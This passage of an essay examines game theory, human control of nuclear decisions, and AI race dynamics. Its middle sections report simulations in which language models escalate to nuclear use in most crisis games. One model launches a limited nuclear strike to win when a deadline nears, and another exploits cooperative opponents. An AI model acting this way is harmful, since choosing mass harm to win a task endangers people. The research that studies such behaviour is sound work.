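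They recommend keeping machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command and the sensors that serve it. They would let states weigh the benefits and drawbacks for conventional sensors, but want any sensor shared with nuclear forces treated as nuclear. They would allow machine learning for some monitoring, such as watching for tampering in supply chains. They also want states to lengthen the time for decisions, keep backups and get better at identifying attackers. Between states, they propose norms against interfering with one another's nuclear systems and personnel, limits on using machine learning as a cyber weapon, and shared security practices. The United States, for example, could lose more than anyone if Russia's nuclear command malfunctioned, so it benefits if Russia's systems are secure.

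This argument is based on computer security and a shared interest in credible deterrence, not on Amadae's critique of game theory, and a game theorist could accept all of it. It even assumes that nuclear states mainly want stability, although the 2018 chapter describes an American strategy that seeks dominance.

That assumption matters most for the norm against interference. Better information could be enough to sustain the norm if the states are in an assurance game, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma they must be able to detect and punish violations. The secrecy of cyber operations is an obstacle in both cases.

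### The rules on human control

In *Computer says, “war”*, an article on AI in decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) find "very little inclination anywhere" to fully automate decisions on nuclear war, though they grant that doing so could in principle strengthen deterrence. Su and colleagues report that experts think no autonomous nuclear weapon system is yet in operation. Several governments have committed to human control.

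| Commitment | What it covers | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Working paper for a treaty conference |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Non-binding summit document backed by 61 states |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Understanding between leaders |
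| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Human action in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Provision in a statute |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Understanding between leaders, as a US official described it |

The American provision is weaker than its place in a statute suggests. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the heading as "Sense of Congress" in its summary of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. That label is for statements of opinion, which usually create no enforceable duty. The summary also describes a policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or the checks on whether an order is genuine. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says the provision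 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Avin and Amadae wanted to keep machine learning out of early warning altogether.

The 2026 understanding covers more decisions but is less certain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) bases its report on an account by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He spoke of military decisions in general, and humans being "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving a list.

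The older commitments are vague too. Su and colleagues found no agreed definition of human control. Some officials mean that a person must take the action (a human in the loop), while others mean that a person supervises and can intervene (a human on the loop). Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position, although the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical".

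Politics provides a stronger safeguard, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not willingly give up the most important decision they could ever make. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is good evidence against a deliberate handover. But a leader can keep full authority and still have no time to use it. The article warns that new missiles could cut a leader's response time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

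AI in conventional forces falls outside most of these commitments. A June 2025 SIPRI paper warns that such systems can shorten a crisis, and that a recommendation nobody can explain may bias a leader towards acting.

### Would a person decide differently?

A human in the loop is not enough to meet Amadae's demand for intelligibility, because a person can approve an action without understanding it. Erskine and Miller make a similar point without the critique of game theory. People tend to accept computer output, a habit known as automation bias, and a president might endorse conclusions that nobody in the room could check. The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations, which may bring the president conflicting advice from different AI systems.

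Scholars disagree about whether AI advice must weaken understanding. In the collection that Erskine and Miller introduce, Renic argues that it stops leaders from developing the moral wisdom and sense of tragedy that decisions about war require. Vold thinks it could help commanders picture their options and make up for exhaustion. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI simulations can expose weak assumptions behind ideas such as escalation dominance. In his own simulations, decisive victories were rare and nuclear use did not reliably bring success. That result counts against planning to win, but it may partly reflect what strategists already believed, because Keay gave the model military doctrine and lessons from war games to work from.

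In a note to the 2018 chapter, Amadae responds to historians who doubt game theory's influence, writing that it shapes policy more as a mentality than through formal payoff tables. If so, putting a person in charge does not remove that influence, because the person may have been trained to think the same way.

How much this matters depends on the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. Petrov understood what an attack would be for, which a machine following a simple launch rule would not. But someone trained in strategic rationality could have made the same judgement, since a fault was much more likely than an attack with so few missiles.

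After a real attack, a person would have both strategic and moral reasons not to retaliate, but a machine with a fixed rule would launch, and an officer trained to obey might too.

Amadae's worry applies most strongly to a limited first strike. A president who thinks about the people the strike would kill may refuse to order it, but one who asks only whether it improves the expected outcome may approve it on the same figures as a machine. Su and colleagues report a related objection to the principle of human control. In closed meetings, some officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that the principle might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

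Keeping people who might refuse to retaliate need not weaken deterrence much. If they refused half the time, the chance of retaliation would still be 50%, far above the 1% and 17% that deterred the attackers in the earlier examples.

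## AI systems as strategic players and the race to build them

In the January 2026 podcast interview, Amadae extended the argument from nuclear command to AI in general. In *The World That Game Theory Built*, the Center for Humane Technology's written companion to the interview, Amadae says that people take an AI arms race to be unavoidable while developers program AI to act as a strategic rational actor, and that together these will "keep feeding back that logic". Officials who believe the race is unavoidable want AI that gives them an advantage, and AI that reasons strategically gives them more reasons to race.

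The interview's hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, use stronger wording than Amadae. Harris called AI "like the maximization of game theory logic", and the episode page, Center for Humane Technology's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), describes it as "the ultimate agent of game theory". Amadae's claim is about how developers build AI, and they could build it differently.

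Taken literally, the claim does not fit language models. Developers train them to continue human text and then to give answers that people rate highly, without writing a payoff table into them. A model could still behave like *Homo strategicus*, and researchers have tested for this by having models play games.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Whoever chose the more escalatory option generally gained "territory", which was a running score. A player won by leading by five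 points.

By Payne's count, the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of threats against cities. The 95% may be too high, because Payne counts every option from a limited strike upwards, including two threats in which nobody fires a weapon. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic objects that these accidents happened 46 times and could only make an action more severe.

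Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play. Without one, it reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached the threshold every time and won six of eight games. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines.

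Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one story, both players were told that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, defeat would end the nation's independence and "all options must be considered".

### What the simulation rewarded

Such instructions matter because a losing player who sees defeat and mutual destruction as equally bad has nothing to lose by escalating. Suppose victory is worth 1 to this player, and defeat and mutual destruction are both worth 0. A last-minute nuclear strike is then worth trying, however small its chance of success. If mutual destruction is worth −10 instead, the strike makes sense only when its chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%.

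Payne's rules do not assign these values, but they are closer to the first case. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided who won, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, objected that the simulator seemed to reward escalation strongly. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make this less puzzling, since a player who concedes while the other holds firm loses territory.

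The grim stories cannot explain all of the nuclear use, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the dispute over mineral rights, where the loser faced only economic and technological decline. The pattern also doesn't seem peculiar to Payne's design. In Keay's simulations for RUSI, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional war, well before its state was in danger of collapse. Keay had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

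### Language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A simpler game makes it easier to see whether models maximise their scores. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models played one another and a set of fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that scored well multiplied between tournament rounds, and weak ones could die out.

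Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted each model to maximise its total score and gave it the payoffs. A player scored 5 for defecting while the other cooperated, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating while the other defected. With these payoffs too, cooperating with an opponent who never forgives a defection scores at least as well on average as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half. They set that chance at 90%, 75% or 25%, so a model maximising its score should have cooperated with such an opponent at the first two settings and defected at the third.

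The models played very differently. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this was disastrous for them, and Gemini eliminated them in one tournament. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal, but still outperformed OpenAI's model when the two played each other. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, kept defecting after its opponent defected once.

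The models played differently under the same instruction, which is some evidence that they weren't all strategic rational actors. It isn't decisive, because repeated games have many equilibria and the best move depends on what a player expects from the opponent. GPT-5.2's play in the crises is harder to explain as maximising. It described accurately how its restraint was losing the game, then chose restraint again. When two copies played each other, they went 40 turns without going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught the model to avoid escalation, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

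Another explanation is that the models imitate what people have written about strategy. All three wrote about credibility, resolve and windows of opportunity, and Payne points out that their training data includes Cold War writing that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne says they showed little horror at nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its effects. If imitation is the cause, Amadae's claim may be right for a different reason, because a model could learn strategic rationality by reading, much as Amadae thinks students do, without anyone programming it in.

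But the three models were presumably trained on many of the same books, and they made very different choices. The rules of the game and each company's training probably explain more of the behaviour than imitation does. Researchers could check this by running the same crises with a heavy penalty for nuclear use. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which describes a simulated border dispute between two AI players, also treats the cause as unknown. Newer models have replaced the ones Payne tested, so his percentages are a poor guide to current systems. His finding about deadlines is more useful, because it gives a reason to doubt a model's restraint if people have tested it only in calm conditions.

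### Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or assurance game

Amadae's way out of the race starts by asking whether a player would cooperate if the other side already had. The answer distinguishes an assurance game from a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Raskin suggested another way out after Amadae brought up *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. More than 100 million Americans watched it, and President Reagan later said it changed his thinking on nuclear strategy. The film made people feel the consequences of defection, which the Center for Humane Technology equates with "mutual nuclear annihilation". "It became existential", Raskin said, so cooperation became rational. The hosts hope a clear picture of where the AI race leads would have the same effect.

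Whether it would depends on who has to race for disaster to follow. In the table below, −1,000 stands for ruin.

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Ruin if both race | Ruin if anyone races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I race, the other holds back | 4 | 4 | −1,000 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| I hold back, the other races | 1 | 1 | −1,000 |

If racing is ruinous only when both sides do it, the game becomes Chicken. A player who is more than 99.9% sure that the other will hold back still does better by racing. Each side can try to make the other hold back by making its own retreat impossible, for instance by borrowing so much for data centres that it can't afford to stop. The other side must then choose between holding back, for a payoff of 1, and ruin. Amadae thinks the nuclear standoff became a game of Chicken.

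If a single racer ruins everyone, a side that races gets −1,000 whatever the other side does. A side that holds back gets 3 if the other also holds back and −1,000 if not, so holding back is never worse than racing and sometimes better. Holding back is then the safe choice even for players who don't trust each other.

Making the loss infinite would not help. A 1% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 99% chance of one, so a player who maximised expected utility would have no reason to prefer the smaller risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rules out infinite utilities of this kind.

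The more realistic cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a lone racer has a 10% chance of ruining everyone, and a second racer adds no danger. If one player holds back, the other gets 3 by also holding back and about −96 by racing. If one player races, the other gets about −99 by holding back and about −98 by racing, so racing is slightly better. This is an assurance game, and a player should hold back if there is even a 1% chance that the other will.

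That result requires each side to believe that its own AI could cause the disaster. A company that thinks itself careful and its rivals reckless may estimate its own risk as near zero, and it will then prefer 4 to 3 again. Persuading people that AI is dangerous could even make it race harder, to keep the technology out of worse hands.

Raskin's proposal is also game theory. It changes the payoffs and recommends whatever the new payoffs favour, without requiring anyone to keep a promise or think as a member of a team. Binmore could accept it without changing his view of rationality.

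### How much of the race is real

One real cause of the rivalry is that cheating on an AI agreement would be hard to detect. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda compares computing power with the material in a bomb. Nuclear inspectors can account for enriched uranium and plutonium, and they have a standard for how much is significant. It is much harder to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too. Rivals might also miss a breakthrough. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but President Truman seems to have doubted well after the test that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

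A lead in AI may also be decisive if it speeds up research on weapons, energy and AI itself. A decisive lead would weaken the usual reason for selfish players to cooperate in a repeated game, because a rival that has fallen too far behind can't punish the leader later.

On the other hand, talk of a race can help cause one. In an assurance game, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and boasts about winning make restraint look less likely. The title of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes the phrase "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". A Chinese official who might have favoured a joint slowdown has less reason to propose one after reading that. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race with China to superintelligence has gone well beyond the evidence and could bring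 about the race it describes. Panda also thinks that AI may spread gradually, as electricity did, in which case being first would matter less.

Some people building AI say they would slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legally binding rules for the leading companies, though he opposes a general pause.

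These calls are good evidence that the companies would rather all slow down than all race. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also prefer mutual cooperation (3 each) to mutual defection (2 each), and would welcome a law that forced both to cooperate. To show that it is in an assurance game, a company would have to slow down once its rivals had, even though it could get away with racing. Public statements can't show this, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down. An enforceable rule would be useful whichever game the companies are in.

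### Trustworthiness and the Finnish students

Amadae's remedies are more personal. People should be trustworthy, which means cooperating if others do. They should also act in solidarity, keep their commitments and say only what they believe.

In the basic assurance game, a frightened player who has already decided to defect gets 3 if the other cooperates and 2 if not. That player has a reason to promise cooperation falsely, so a promise between strangers is weak evidence even when both would prefer mutual cooperation. A reputation for honesty solves this problem. Commitment can also make cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, provided both players keep promises even to their own disadvantage and each knows this about the other.

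Payne's simulations show that a player can be exploited for being trustworthy. In the open-ended games, opponents believed GPT-5.2 when it signalled restraint, and they took advantage of it. Amadae's rule is safer than unconditional cooperation because it does not require anyone to keep cooperating with a player who defects. But the rule is much harder to apply to a company or a state, because a new chief executive or president may not feel bound by a predecessor's word, and outsiders can't easily see what the leaders intend.

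Amadae offers Finland as evidence that people can live by these rules. Finnish students "just cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Amadae says, so teaching it to them is "a crime of some kind". This is Amadae's informal observation as their teacher. Classmates who will meet again have reasons to cooperate that the payoff table leaves out, and their behaviour in class does not show how a course in game theory would affect them.

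Experiments on economics students give the worry some support. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that about 60% of economics students defected in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma played for money, compared with 39% of other students. They also followed two introductory economics classes for a semester. Students whose lecturer specialised in game theory became more cynical about honesty than students whose lecturer specialised in economic development, which is close to what Amadae fears. However, this part of the study relied on hypothetical questions, and the lecturers may have differed in more than their specialism.

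Later studies suggest that the gap comes mostly from who chooses to study economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier used records from the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give to two funds for fellow students. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), they found that the economics students who gave less had done so since they arrived, and that their training did not make them less generous. In 2021 Daniele Girardi and colleagues reported that four microeconomics courses had no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on how selfish they thought other people were.

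These were mainly economics courses, and a course built around the Prisoner's Dilemma might have a stronger effect, but the results make it unlikely that students always adopt the outlook of the player in the game, as Amadae has suggested they do. A lecturer worried about this could teach the assurance game alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma and ask students which one they think they are in.
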